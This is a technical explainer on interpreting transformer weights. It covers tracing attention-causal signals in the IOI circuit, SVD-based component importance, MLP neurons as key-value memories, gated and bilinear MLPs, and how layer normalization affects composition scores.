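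The filter helps a great deal in GPT-2 small. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 components to find which heads contribute to name mover 9.9 at the final "to", many heads had high values and the known ones did not stand out. When they used only the signal components, head 8.6 clearly had the highest value, and the S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible. When they traced the whole circuit without the filter, they missed most of the known heads.

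### The IOI circuit as a communication graph

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts back from the three name movers and merged the results into one graph. Keeping only connections that occurred more than 170 times left 21 heads. Eleven of these belong to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found by patching, so the precision is 0.52. Sixteen heads of that circuit could have appeared in the graph, so the recall is 0.69. Both figures are slightly inflated because the 16 include the name movers, where the trace starts.

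The other ten heads may be errors, or they may be parts of the computation that patching missed. The full graph has some plausible candidates for missed parts, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the S-inhibition head 8.6. The graph also shows that the information name movers use to identify "Mary" enters the stream at that token's position in very early layers, a part of the circuit that the earlier work had not traced. This information seems to mark the token as a name, because the 12 key directions that head 9.9 used most often cleanly separated names from all other words in the prompts.

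To test a connection, Franco and Crovella projected the earlier head's output onto the signal directions and subtracted the result from the residual stream, or added it a second time. Subtracting usually reduced the model's preference for the right name, and adding usually increased it. Larger connections generally had larger effects. As a control, they used the same number of directions chosen at random from the head's other components. The edits were tiny, and those made only at the later head's input generally left the stream vector with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original.

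Some edits at the input of name mover 9.6 were exceptions. They lowered the head's attention to the token as expected, but the model's answers improved. A trace explains why a head attends to a token, but the effect of that attention on the answer also depends on later computation.

### Comparing the attended token with the others

The 2024 method explains a single score, but attention depends on differences between scores. Adding the same number to a head's scores for all positions leaves the softmax unchanged, so a component can have a large term and no effect on attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore changed what they decompose. Their poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the score $s_{ij}$ of the attended position minus the average score of the others:

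$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne j} s_{im},$$

where $n$ is the number of positions the head can attend to. This is still linear in the key vectors, so it splits into 64 terms as before, with $x_j$ replaced by the difference between $x_j$ and the average of the other stream vectors.

They use it to look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. In practice, they take the fewest singular components whose terms add up to the relative attention, and then the fewest earlier components whose contributions add up to it.

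Relative attention is always positive when the attention weight exceeds $1/n$, the weight under uniform attention. Removing all of it therefore guarantees that the weight falls to $1/n$ or below. But the weight can reach $1/n$ before all the relative attention is removed, so a trace can include more signals than necessary. For example, with scores of 3, 1 and −3, the middle token has a relative attention of 1, but its attention weight is only 12%, already below $1/3$.

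The method also found signals with no obvious connection to the task. Franco and Crovella call them control signals and say they cause attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a head's unused attention. Some of the signals' directions are nearly identical across many heads, which suggests that the heads coordinate through a shared signal.

### Does sparsity show that the directions are features?

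Franco and colleagues predict this sparsity for heads whose singular vectors match features, and first checked this in their toy model. The terms became sparse during training, but only for inputs that contained the relevant features. The size of a term also followed the strength of the corresponding features.

They then looked at the IOI heads of Pythia-160m, which has many training checkpoints available. By the end of training, one to four components were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. The number was also low for most heads in GPT-2 small.

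Such counts can exaggerate sparsity, because negative terms make the total easier to reach. If the terms are 6, 5, 4, −5 and −4, the first alone equals the total, although all five are of similar size. A second measure that Franco and colleagues used avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k |t_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k t_k^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if all $n$ terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. It is 0.98 for the five terms above, so they are not sparse. In Pythia, the measure fell during training much as it did in the toy model.

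The drop vanished when Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. The result shows that the directions are special for these inputs, which is necessary for them to be features but not sufficient. They acknowledge that some singular vectors might instead align with directions common to many features. Some heads also showed much less sparsity than others.

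### Tracing through the softmax

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a refined version, ACC++, that makes two changes. It no longer selects directions first and writers second. Every combination of one writer (an earlier head, an MLP or the token embeddings) and one singular direction is a separate candidate. ACC++ also measures each candidate's effect on the actual attention weight, by a method called integrated gradients. If candidate $a$ adds $c_{am}$ to the score of position $m$, its importance for the attended position $j$ is

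$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 p_j(\tau)\Big(c_{aj} - \sum_m p_m(\tau)\,c_{am}\Big)\,d\tau,$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the attention the head would have if all its scores were multiplied by $\tau$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at $j$ with what it adds on average, so a candidate that raises all scores equally gets zero. The algorithm removes candidates in order of importance until the attention weight drops below a threshold, usually between $1.5/n$ and $2.5/n$. The removed candidates are the signals.

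This changes the result in the four-component example. Suppose the head can also attend to three other positions, each with a score of 0 to which no candidate contributes, and ignore the scaling of scores. The attention weight is then almost 1. Removing what A writes along direction 2 lowers the score to 2.4 and the weight to 79%, still above the higher threshold of 62.5%. The next candidate is what B writes along direction 0, which contributes 6 points. Also removing this lowers the weight to below 1%. So the trace now includes B, through a component that the older rule discarded as noise.

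On real prompts, ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than the 2025 method. These are the averages for IOI:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160m | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most signals use only one singular direction. Agreement with the known circuits stayed about the same, so the 2025 method probably included many unnecessary connections.

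Each prompt gets its own graph, so prompts can be compared. GPT-2 small's graphs fall into two groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second, while Pythia-160m's graphs group by the wording of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals that reach its queries in one group have negative cosine similarity with those in the other. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that the inhibition channel encodes which position to avoid, with "first" at one end and "second" at the other.

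A language model also wrote a short description of each signal, such as "second item in a parallel pair", based on the texts where the signal was strongest. A description counted as interpretable if a judge model matched it to those texts significantly more often than to random ones. This held for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only requires a description to do better than chance, and the share is lowest in the largest of the three models.

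### Several computations in one head

Tracing finds the directions behind one act of attention. Ahmad and colleagues select directions for a whole task instead, with masks that they train on its prompts. They decompose the QK and OV matrices of every head. In MLPs, they decompose the matrices before and after the nonlinearity separately, because the two don't combine into one. The output of a masked OV or MLP matrix is

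$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top\big(m_k x + (1-m_k)\,x'\big),$$

where $x'$ comes from the altered prompt and $m_k$ is the mask. In QK matrices, the masks simply shrink the components, since mixing in a second input would blend two sets of scores inside one softmax. Training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original $p$, and the second penalizes every direction kept.

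| Task in GPT-2 small | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Completing a number with a larger one | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 | – | – |

The selected directions preserved the predictions much better than equally simple baselines that kept the strongest directions or random ones. Accuracy dropped little on the pronoun task, but the exact match of 0.33 on the number task suggests that the masks left out a good deal there.

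Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions with high mask values in name mover 9.6. The strongest responds to the first token of the prompt, with values 20 to 25 times larger than those for later tokens. Another separates names from actions. In one prompt, "Jerry" and "Mary" have values of about 2.8, while "went" and "gave" are below −4. The third responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Its value is 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second.

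The evidence that these are separate computations is limited. Two of the three directions respond to names, and the activations only show what each direction correlates with. A stronger test would remove one direction and check whether the others still perform their functions. The first-token direction looks distinct, but it also appears in other heads and on other tasks, so it may have more to do with attention sinks than with finding "Mary". The pronoun task provides better causal evidence, because changing a single number along a "he" or "she" direction flipped the model's choice every time.

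### How much of a head's rank real inputs use

A head that needs only a few directions for one token pair may need others for the next. To see how many matter across a whole dataset, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, score each QK component by its strength and by how much tokens vary along it:

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_k^\top x)\,\mathrm{Var}(v_k^\top x)}.$$

If all keys have the same projection on $v_k$, the component adds the same number to every score, and the softmax removes it.

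The test used RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model, to answer questions about a text. In the last four layers, 29 of 64 components per head were enough on average to carry 70% of the total importance. Deleting the rest lowered the F1 score, a measure of answer quality, only from 83.01 to 82.85. Applying the same 70% rule to the middle four layers cut it to about 52, so the effect of deleting a fixed share of importance can vary greatly between layers. The location of the removable components also depends on the task. In models for sentiment, image classification and text generation, they were mostly in early to middle layers.

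Ranking components by singular value alone works much worse. On a second question-answering dataset, ranking the middle layers' components this way gave an F1 score of 20.7, compared with 59.8 for the ranking that includes variance, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more components per head.

However, the formula also gives zero when all queries have the same projection $c$ and only the keys vary, even though such a component changes attention. It adds $\sigma_k\,c\,v_k^\top x_j$ to the scores, which differs between keys, so it shifts every position's attention toward the same tokens, much as in an attention sink. Some components that Sanyal and colleagues count as unused may have this role.

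### What tracing adds to patching whole heads

Tracing requires one run of the model on the original prompt, while path patching requires many runs and a set of altered sentences, and its results are usually averages over prompts. Tracing also identifies which directions carry a signal and which token the signal passes through, whereas patching a whole head changes everything the head writes along the tested route.

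Because tracing leaves the model intact, backup heads don't take over and hide a head's contribution. For the same reason, a trace can't show what the backup heads would do, so one still has to remove a component to find out what happens without it.

MLPs are the largest gap in the tracing. The 2024 method leaves them out. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but can't trace what made the MLP produce it, so the traced route stops there.

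Signals that cancel are another problem. The 2024 method follows only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella observed that large negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token. ACC++ includes negative contributions when it calculates attention, but it removes the candidates that support the attention, so a signal that opposed the attention but was outweighed does not appear in the graph. Neither method explains why a head failed to attend to a token it should have attended to.

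These traces all follow queries and keys, so the graph does not show V-composition, such as the route from head 3.0 through the values of head 8.6. Tracing V-composition requires a separate analysis of the OV matrix.

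## MLP weights: what neurons read, write and pass to each other

Attention traces stop at MLPs because no fixed matrix connects what an MLP reads to what it writes. Leaving out constants, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_m g(r_m^\top x)\,w_m.$$

Without $g$, this would be the matrix $\sum_m w_m r_m^\top$ times $x$, and we could decompose that matrix like an OV matrix. With $g$, multiplying by that matrix can give a completely different result from the layer. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If $g$ is ReLU and two neurons have read directions $r$ and $-r$ and the same write direction $w$, the matrix is $wr^\top - wr^\top = 0$, but the layer writes $|r^\top x|\,w$.

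One workaround is to run the model on a text and replace $g$ by its slope $g'$ at each neuron's actual input. The result is the layer's Jacobian,

$$J(x) = \sum_m g'(r_m^\top x)\,w_m r_m^\top,$$

which predicts how a small change in $x$ changes the output. For the two neurons above, it is $wr^\top$ when $r^\top x$ is positive and $-wr^\top$ when it is negative. A Jacobian therefore describes the layer near one input, and another text can reverse it.

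There are two ways to analyze MLPs from the weights alone. One is to study neurons one at a time, because $g$ changes how much a single neuron writes but not the line along which the neuron writes. The other is to train models whose MLPs omit $g$.

### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), an early account of single neurons, compares an MLP layer to a memory with one cell per neuron. A neuron's read direction is the cell's key, its write direction is the cell's value, and $g(r_m^\top x)$ determines how much of the value the layer adds to its output. The paper conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text and that the value represents the tokens likely to follow it. If so, one can interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it and projecting its write direction onto the vocabulary.

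Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so most researchers turned to learned dictionaries of features instead. Recent results are more favorable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests neurons of Gemma 3 4B against transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features. The texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but neurons did noticeably worse over the full range of activations. So a key and its value describe a neuron best when it is strongly active.

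### Connections between neurons

A neuron $m$ with activation $a_m$ adds $a_m w_m$ to the stream, which contributes $a_m r_n^\top w_m$ to the input of a later neuron $n$. The composition score, here the absolute cosine between $w_m$ and $r_n$, discards the sign, but the sign is useful in GPT-2. Strong activations there are always positive, so a strongly active $m$ pushes $n$ towards activating if the cosine is positive and away from it if the cosine is negative.

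GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. Wang compared their cosines with those expected for random directions:

| Absolute cosine at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | practically 0 | 2,066 |

Most pairs look random, and the spread of the whole distribution is within 3% of the chance value. The excess over chance is in the tail, where about one pair in 4,400 has a cosine of 0.2 or more. Wang calls only the 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or above "wires", and the highest cosine among them is 0.89. GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160m have as many candidate pairs as GPT-2 small but only 376 and 725 wires, respectively.

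A cosine of 0.2 is far beyond chance, but it means that only a fifth of the length of the writer's output falls along the reader's direction, and the reader also receives input from thousands of other components. Wang therefore checked whether wired neurons are active together on ordinary text. Their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs, so most wires are not dormant. The correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, because two neurons that respond to the same earlier signal would also correlate. Freezing the writers and measuring the readers would distinguish the two explanations.

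### Connections between neurons and heads

The same score works when only one of the components is a neuron. For a head that writes to a neuron, and for a neuron that writes to a head's keys, it is

$$C_{\text{head}\to m} = \frac{\|W_{OV}^\top r_m\|}{\|W_{OV}\|_F\,\|r_m\|}, \qquad C_{m\to\text{keys}} = \frac{\|W_{QK}\,w_m\|}{\|W_{QK}\|_F\,\|w_m\|}.$$

The second formula is the score for a single component of a head, with the neuron's write direction replacing a singular vector. It changes in the same way for queries and values.

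Wang used it to rank the neurons that write to GPT-2 small's five induction heads. Many of the top neurons are in layer 4, which also contains the previous-token head 4.11. Still, neurons write less strongly to induction heads than to most other heads in the same layer. Four of the five induction heads ranked in the bottom three of their layer's twelve heads.

To test the ranking, Wang froze the top neurons at their average activations and measured how much less the model gained from seeing a random sequence a second time. In GPT-2, freezing the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the gain. Freezing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while freezing the same number of random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. In Pythia-160m, freezing the top neurons removed 37.1% and freezing random ones removed 5.1%, but that model also became much worse at predicting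 ordinary text, so some of the loss may be general damage. The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the weights identify neurons that matter to induction, though their contribution is spread over hundreds of them. No comparable experiment has tested the wires between neurons.

### Neurons with two read directions

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a second read direction, the gate direction $p_m$:

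$$\Delta_m = g(p_m^\top x)\,(r_m^\top x)\,w_m.$$

Here $g$ is usually GELU or the similar Swish function, $g(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$. When $p_m^\top x$ is positive, the gate is open and the neuron writes along $w_m$ or against it, depending on the sign of $r_m^\top x$. When $p_m^\top x$ is negative, the gate is closed, but the neuron still writes a small amount with the sign reversed because $g$ is slightly below zero, with a minimum of $-0.28$ for Swish and $-0.17$ for GELU.

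*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies these neurons by comparing the directions they read with the direction they write. It counts two directions as matching if the absolute value of their cosine exceeds 0.5. Flipping the signs of both $r_m$ and $w_m$ leaves a neuron's output unchanged, so the sign of the cosine between the gate and write directions carries no information, which leaves six classes. Gerstner and Schütze originally called strengthening "enrichment" and weakening "depletion".

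| Input direction compared with write direction | Gate direction matches write direction | Gate direction does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Strengthening | Conditional strengthening |
| Opposite | Weakening | Conditional weakening |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a neuron's input and write directions both represent the word "review", and its gate direction represents the expectation of a verb. When a verb is likely to come next, this conditional strengthening neuron amplifies whatever component the stream already has along the "review" direction, whether positive or negative. If instead the gate direction represents "review" and the input direction represents the expectation of a verb, it is a proportional change neuron, which adds "review" when a verb is likely and subtracts it otherwise.

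Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 half do. Over 80% of these neurons are conditionally strengthening. In every model, the median cosine between input and write directions is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The cosines are rarely close to 1, so even strengthening neurons usually add something related to what they read. For example, a neuron might add "Dublin" on reading "Ireland".

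Gerstner and Schütze suggest that strengthening in early layers builds up information about the things a text mentions, and that weakening in late layers removes what the next token does not need. They had not yet tested either idea by ablation. The order is reversed in GPT-2, where weakening neurons are mostly in early layers, so findings about its neurons may not carry over to gated models.

The two read directions of most gated neurons are almost perpendicular, yet they often stand for the same concept. This can happen because $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. If both read directions were $(1,0)$, the gate would be open and the output positive on half of the plane. With $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, that happens on only a quarter of it, so the neuron detects the concept more precisely. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

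### When the weights mislead about a neuron

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows how much a neuron's behaviour can differ from such a classification. It writes along the direction of the word "again". Both of its read directions point roughly the opposite way, so by its weights it is a weakening neuron. The two read directions have a cosine of 0.72, so the two readings would have opposite signs for only about 25% of stream vectors pointing in random directions.

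In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded the neuron's activations on 20 million tokens. The gate was open and the input reading negative on 67.7% of them, though this combination should be rare judging by the neuron's weights. The strongest of these activations usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The activations related to "again" came from the 17% of tokens on which both readings were negative, for instance at "once", where "again" is a likely continuation. There, the closed gate gives a small negative number, which becomes a small positive one when multiplied by the negative input reading, so the neuron adds a little "again". The neuron is classed as weakening, but it has a strengthening effect in these cases, where its role is easiest to recognize.

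A single read direction can also mix unrelated patterns. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weight vectors into groups of related tokens. In one example, the gate direction contains a group around "negative" and another around "until". The neuron activated positively on text about negation and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". A plain list of the nearest tokens would have mixed the two groups.

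Closed gates matter even more when summing over a whole layer. If a neuron's input and write directions are the same unit vector, a gate reading of 1 gives a Swish value of 0.73, so the neuron adds 73% of what the stream contains along that direction. A gate reading of $-1$ gives $-0.27$, so the neuron subtracts 27%. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token in the ten gated models they studied. They also found that strengthening neurons make up 53% to 91% of the layers they examined, counting every neuron with a positive overlap between input and write directions, which is a looser criterion than the 0.5 threshold.

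Gated MLPs mostly cancel part of what earlier components add to the residual stream, although their weights suggest amplification. When an earlier component adds a vector, the next gated MLP cancels 15% to 46% of its length, averaged over directions. The effect varies widely by direction, and the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

To test what makes the outputs of neighbouring MLP layers partly cancel, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually setting the negative part of Swish to zero. The average cosine between these outputs rose from $-0.18$ to 0.02, while the same training with the normal function left it at $-0.17$. The change also raised the model's loss from 2.72 to 2.89. An MLP damps the previous layer's output at the same token slightly less than the previous layer's output at some other token, so the damping doesn't selectively remove particular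 features that the previous layer wrote.

### Bilinear MLPs

Most of these complications come from $g$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs without it, in which each neuron simply multiplies its two readings:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_m (p_m^\top x)(r_m^\top x)\,w_m.$$

The layer is still not linear, since doubling $x$ quadruples the output, but the weights now describe it completely. To see how, choose an output direction $u$, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The layer's output along $u$ is

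$$u^\top \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_m (u^\top w_m)\,(x^\top p_m)(r_m^\top x) = x^\top \Big(\sum_m (u^\top w_m)\,p_m r_m^\top\Big)\,x.$$

The matrix in brackets contains one number for each ordered pair of stream coordinates. Because the same $x$ stands on both sides, only the sum of the entries for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ matters, and we can replace each of them by their average. The result is the symmetric matrix

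$$Q_u = \tfrac12\sum_m (u^\top w_m)\,\big(p_m r_m^\top + r_m p_m^\top\big).$$

Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$u^\top \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q_u\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is an input direction that raises the output along $u$ if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative, and no two eigenvectors interact. Keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation of $Q_u$ for a given number of directions. Because the input's component along $v_i$ is squared, inputs along $v_i$ and $-v_i$ have the same effect.

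Here is an example with two neurons and a two-dimensional stream. Let $x_1$ measure whether the text contains a negation and $x_2$ whether it leads one to expect a negative word. Neuron 1 has read directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, neuron 2 has $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and both write along $u$ with strength 1. Together they compute

$$(x_1+x_2)(x_1+2x_2) + (x_1-x_2)(-x_1+2x_2) = 6\,x_1x_2.$$

So $Q_u = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalue 3 for $v_+ = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $-3$ for $v_- = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

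| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Term for $v_+$ | Term for $v_-$ | Output along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Each neuron responds to either feature alone, but the layer responds only to the combination, as the zero diagonal of $Q_u$ shows. Either feature alone activates both eigenvectors of $Q_u$ equally, and their opposite contributions cancel. The two features together activate only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

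### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues first trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. In the classifiers for handwritten digits, each digit had only a few large eigenvalues, and the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. Two of the eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top bar in different positions. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without regularization, the eigenvectors also had weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which made overfitting visible in the weights. They used one of these eigenvectors to construct, without running the model, a pattern of edge pixels that made it misread other digits.

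In another test, a classifier had to learn a hidden rule based on whether an image looked more like a certain picture of a 1 or its negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it showed the picture. Other researchers had already worked out the rule, but they needed the training data and a hint. The comparison is a little unfair because they had to explain the original network, whereas Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one for the same task.

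For language, Pearce and colleagues used a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature, found with a sparse autoencoder, promotes words like "good" after a negation. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, and works much like the example above. Negation features and features that promote words like "bad" interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with themselves. When both occur, the layer turns a prediction of "bad" into one of "good". An approximation built from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

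A broader test covered many features in three models, two of them trained on web text. The approximation's correlation with the true activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little more than half of the variance. Pearce and colleagues also counted only tokens on which the feature was active, so the correlations measure how well a few eigenvectors predict a feature's strength, but not whether they predict when it turns on.

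Removing $g$ lowers model quality only slightly. Bilinear layers outperform ordinary ReLU layers at language modelling and come close to layers with a Swish gate. Pearce and colleagues measured the same loss for bilinear and Swish-gated layers given equal training time, and slightly higher loss for bilinear layers given equal data.

### What carries over to ordinary models

Even in a bilinear model, the weights are not always enough, because the method needs an output direction to start from. In a one-layer classifier the unembedding supplies it, but in deeper models Pearce and colleagues took it from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on activations. Applying an SVD to the interaction matrices of all output directions together removes the need to choose a direction, but they demonstrated this only on digits. Like singular vectors, eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, so they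 can mix features that are not. The analysis also covers only one layer at a time, and each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial.

In an ordinary gated MLP, the formula is a good approximation for neurons whose gates are wide open. With gate and input readings of 3, a Swish neuron has an activation of 8.6, and a bilinear one has 9. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this to give each strongly active neuron a single read direction. The product of the readings is

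$$(p_m^\top x)(r_m^\top x) = \tfrac14\big((r_m+p_m)^\top x\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big((r_m-p_m)^\top x\big)^2,$$

so large positive activations come from inputs along $r_m + p_m$ and large negative ones from inputs along $r_m - p_m$. They treat the two signs as separate features. If $p_m$ and $r_m$ have equal length, these directions are the eigenvectors of the neuron's own interaction matrix.

The approximation fails for closed gates. If the gate reading changes to $-3$, the bilinear neuron's activation is $-9$ but the Swish neuron's is only $-0.4$. Since most gates are closed at any given token, a matrix $Q_u$ computed from all the neurons of an ordinary layer would contain mostly interactions that $g$ suppresses. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes layers with ReLU gates as piecewise quadratic. This suggests a partial remedy of computing $Q_u$ from the open neurons alone, since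 such a layer is exactly quadratic while the set of open gates stays the same. But finding the open gates requires running the model, and the set changes from token to token.

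## Normalization, position encoding and shared keys

The formulas so far mostly treat a component's input as the residual stream itself, but real models normalize the stream before each read. Most models since GPT-2 have also changed how attention encodes position, how many heads share weights, and in some cases how outputs are added to the stream. Correcting the matrix is enough to account for some of these changes, but others introduce a text-dependent factor between the components that write to the stream and those that read from it.

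### Folding normalization into the read weights

GPT-2 applies layer normalization (LayerNorm) to a copy of the stream before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned constant. Let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of gains, $\beta$ the vector of constants, and $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ the matrix that subtracts the average. A component with read matrix $R$ and bias $b$ then computes

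$$R\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{(RGP)\,x}{s(x)} + (R\beta + b).$$

So the true read matrix is $R' = RGP$, and the constants merge into a single bias. Since $PP = P$, we can also replace every write matrix $W$ by $PW$ without changing the model. This leaves the product $R'W$ unchanged but can shrink $\|W\|_F$, which affects the composition score.

Leaving out the gain can hide a connection completely. Suppose a neuron's raw read direction is $(1,1)$, an earlier neuron writes along $(1,-1)$, and the gains are 3 and 1. The raw directions are perpendicular. With the gain folded in, the read direction is $(3,1)$, and the cosine is $2/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. (The example leaves out the subtraction of the average, as does RMSNorm, the variant that most recent models use. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and usually has no constant, so the read matrix is simply $RG$.)

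The scale $s(x)$ can't be folded into any matrix because it depends on the whole stream vector, which varies with position and text. But it divides every writer's contribution to a given read by the same number, so the ratios between contributions are exact within that read, though not across positions or layers. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) points out that the stream can grow in proportion to depth, so the same written vector makes up a shrinking share of what later components receive. The composition score doesn't capture this because it ignores the overall size of both matrices.

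Normalization also weakens the rule that a writer can't affect a reader if $R'W = 0$. Such a writer passes no information along the directions the reader reads, but it still adds to $s(x)$. If its contribution to the centered stream is perpendicular to the rest and makes up a tenth of the stream's squared length, it shrinks what the reader receives from other writers by about 5%.

### How much folding changes the scores

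Yamagiwa and colleagues compared scores from GPT-2 small's original weights with scores from folded and centered weights. They took the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each of queries, keys and values. With the Projection Kernel, 57 of the 60 pairs remained on the list after folding, compared with 16 for the composition score (1 for queries, 4 for keys and 11 for values).

Part of the reason may be that the kernel ignores how strongly the heads use each direction. Subtracting the average removes one direction from the stream, which can change the kernel by at most 2 out of 64. But it can change the composition score a lot if that direction accounted for much of a head's weight.

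This sensitivity is better read as a reason to fold before computing the composition score, because the folded matrix is the one that multiplies the normalized stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead treat the sensitivity as a weakness of the score. They used the original weights to test how well each score finds known heads, so the composition score's poor result in GPT-2 small doesn't show how well it would do after folding.

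Researchers can easily make this choice by accident. TransformerLens, a popular library for this research, used to fold weights by default when loading a model. It introduced a new loader in April 2026 that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding, and removed the old one in September. The same script can therefore rank heads differently depending on the library version.

Attention weights normally sum to one, so a head's value bias $b_V$ adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, at every position, and we can move it into the output bias. This fails in models whose attention weights need not sum to one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of open models, each head has a learned term in its softmax denominator that can bring the sum close to zero. A query bias adds a term to the attention scores that depends only on the key, and an MLP bias shifts the point at which a neuron becomes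 active.

### Normalization in other places

Some models normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream. The gain then folds into the write matrices, but the scale depends on the combined output of all the layer's heads, so one head can shrink what another writes. BERT normalizes the stream itself after each addition. An early contribution therefore passes through a gain and a centering matrix at every later step, and the virtual weights become

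$$R\,(G_n P)\cdots(G_1 P)\,W,$$

apart from the scales. The inserted matrices are fixed, so this is still computable, but $RW$ alone is the wrong product.

DeepSeek-V4 also applies RMSNorm to each query and key inside the head. Leaving out the gains, the score is then proportional to

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j}{\|W_Q^\top x_i\|\,\|W_K^\top x_j\|}.$$

The scale of the stream cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The score now depends only on the angle between query and key, so writing the same query with a larger magnitude doesn't change the score.

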